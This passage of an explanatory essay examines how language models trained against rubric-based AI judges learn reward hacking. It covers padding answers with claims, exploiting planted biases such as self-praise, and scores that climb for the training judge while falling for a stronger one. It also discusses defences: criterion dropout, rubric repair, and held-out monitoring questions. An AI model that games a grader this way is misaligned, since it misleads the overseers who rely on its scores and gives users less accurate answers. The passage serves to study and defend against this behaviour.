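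About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this encourages longer answers with more claims, some of them wrong, though they have shown only a correlation. A rubric for estimates could easily have the same fault, since a model can add assumptions, citations, ranges and limitations. It is harder to write a criterion for a factor that nobody thought of.

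*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on medical questions from outside the training set. The training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. The score from a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. Consistent harshness would explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's rose.

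Their defence is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always works. This only slowed the decline. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the defence, and 18.0 or 16.4 points with it.

These studies had to use one model's judgement to assess another's. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of the resulting uncertainty by planting the bias themselves. They gave a model a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for its own answer, and tracked its score with and without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, a set of health questions they also used for training, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without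 the bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it took 116 steps to exploit a bonus for certain words and 478 steps to exploit one for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. Careful estimators tend to cite sources and discuss uncertainty, so a judge that rewards citations and caveats for their own sake has a bias that a model would exploit early.

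A developer can also try to repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this before training starts, and argues that methods such as dropping criteria leave the underlying defects in place. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a system that adds rules during training, including penalties for tricks as they appear. Repairing the rubric before training can miss tricks that only training would reveal, while adding rules during training penalizes a trick only after it has been rewarded for a while.

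Stopping training in time may be more practical. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers that the model wrote with the rubric in view and measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier judges' scores. The weak judge's own score showed no sign of that peak. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

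### A contest with an AI judge

In February 2025, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) offered $300 for the most interesting Fermi estimate and used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to mark the entries. Surprise counted for 40% of the score, while robustness, model quality and relevance to QURI's audience counted for 20% each. The rules gave no direct credit for accuracy. Claude marked every entry three times on each criterion, and the organisers averaged the results.

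The weights favoured surprise. An entry that gained three points for surprise would score lower overall only if it lost more than six points across the other three criteria combined. One commenter objected that an extreme number might just be wrong. QURI replied that a surprising but poor model would lose marks elsewhere and get a mediocre score, but this is true only if the judge recognises that the model is poor.

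The published *Evaluation Results* (2025) give some reason to doubt the robustness scores. The judge was prompted to treat 5 out of 10 as the median, but all eight entries scored above 5 for robustness. The winning entry estimated that climate migration would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion. In all three runs, the judge named the same weak point, an assumption that 15% of migrants would move to innovation hubs, but still gave the entry 7, 7 and 7.5 for robustness.

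The organisers could deduct marks from entries that seemed designed to please the judge, typically 10% to 40% and all of them in extreme cases. They intended the deduction to exceed whatever the entrant had gained. After what they called a cursory look, they applied no penalties. But a participant found an ordinary software error in the scoring program, and correcting it changed the winner.

The contest is very weak evidence that such a grade would survive training. It had only eight entries, a small prize, and a limit of three entries per person. Entrants could read the judge's instructions, but they got no series of scores to learn from, whereas a model in training gets a score for every attempt and adjusts to it. In the planted-bias experiments, exploitation appeared after 68 to 478 training steps, each with many scored answers. The contest also can't show whether higher-scoring estimates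 were more accurate, because its questions had no known answers.

### Marking a model and training it

For a one-off evaluation, the defences that take less effort may be enough. A grader can approve the formula in advance, hide the total from the estimators and set the ranges independently. The model could exploit weaknesses in these defences only by chance or because earlier training had taught it similar habits.

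Choosing the highest-marked of several answers optimizes only weakly for the grade. Suppose marks have a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy and a user picks the highest-marked of 16 answers. That answer's mark will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average and, if the relationship is linear, its accuracy will be about 0.7 standard deviations above average. Training can push marks far beyond those of the 16 answers by producing kinds of answers that did not exist when the correlation was measured.

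Most of the defences don't give a training process any new information about accuracy. Fixing the formula, weighting the marks and separating the estimators all reduce the marks a model can gain from particular tricks, but it may find others. Hidden questions and random measurements do give the training process that information, because a model can earn those marks consistently only by being close to a true value. They are also the most expensive defences, so a developer will be tempted to use as few as possible.

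A developer should keep some of these questions out of the reward and use them only to monitor training. If marks for the working keep rising while accuracy on the monitoring questions falls, the model is probably gaming the grade, and the developer can stop or go back to an earlier version. But if the developer chooses the version that scores best on the monitoring questions, that score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good models, and chance moves each one's accuracy score by about 2 points. The best of the 20 will look nearly 4 points better than it is. The developer therefore needs a final set of questions that wasn't used to choose the model.
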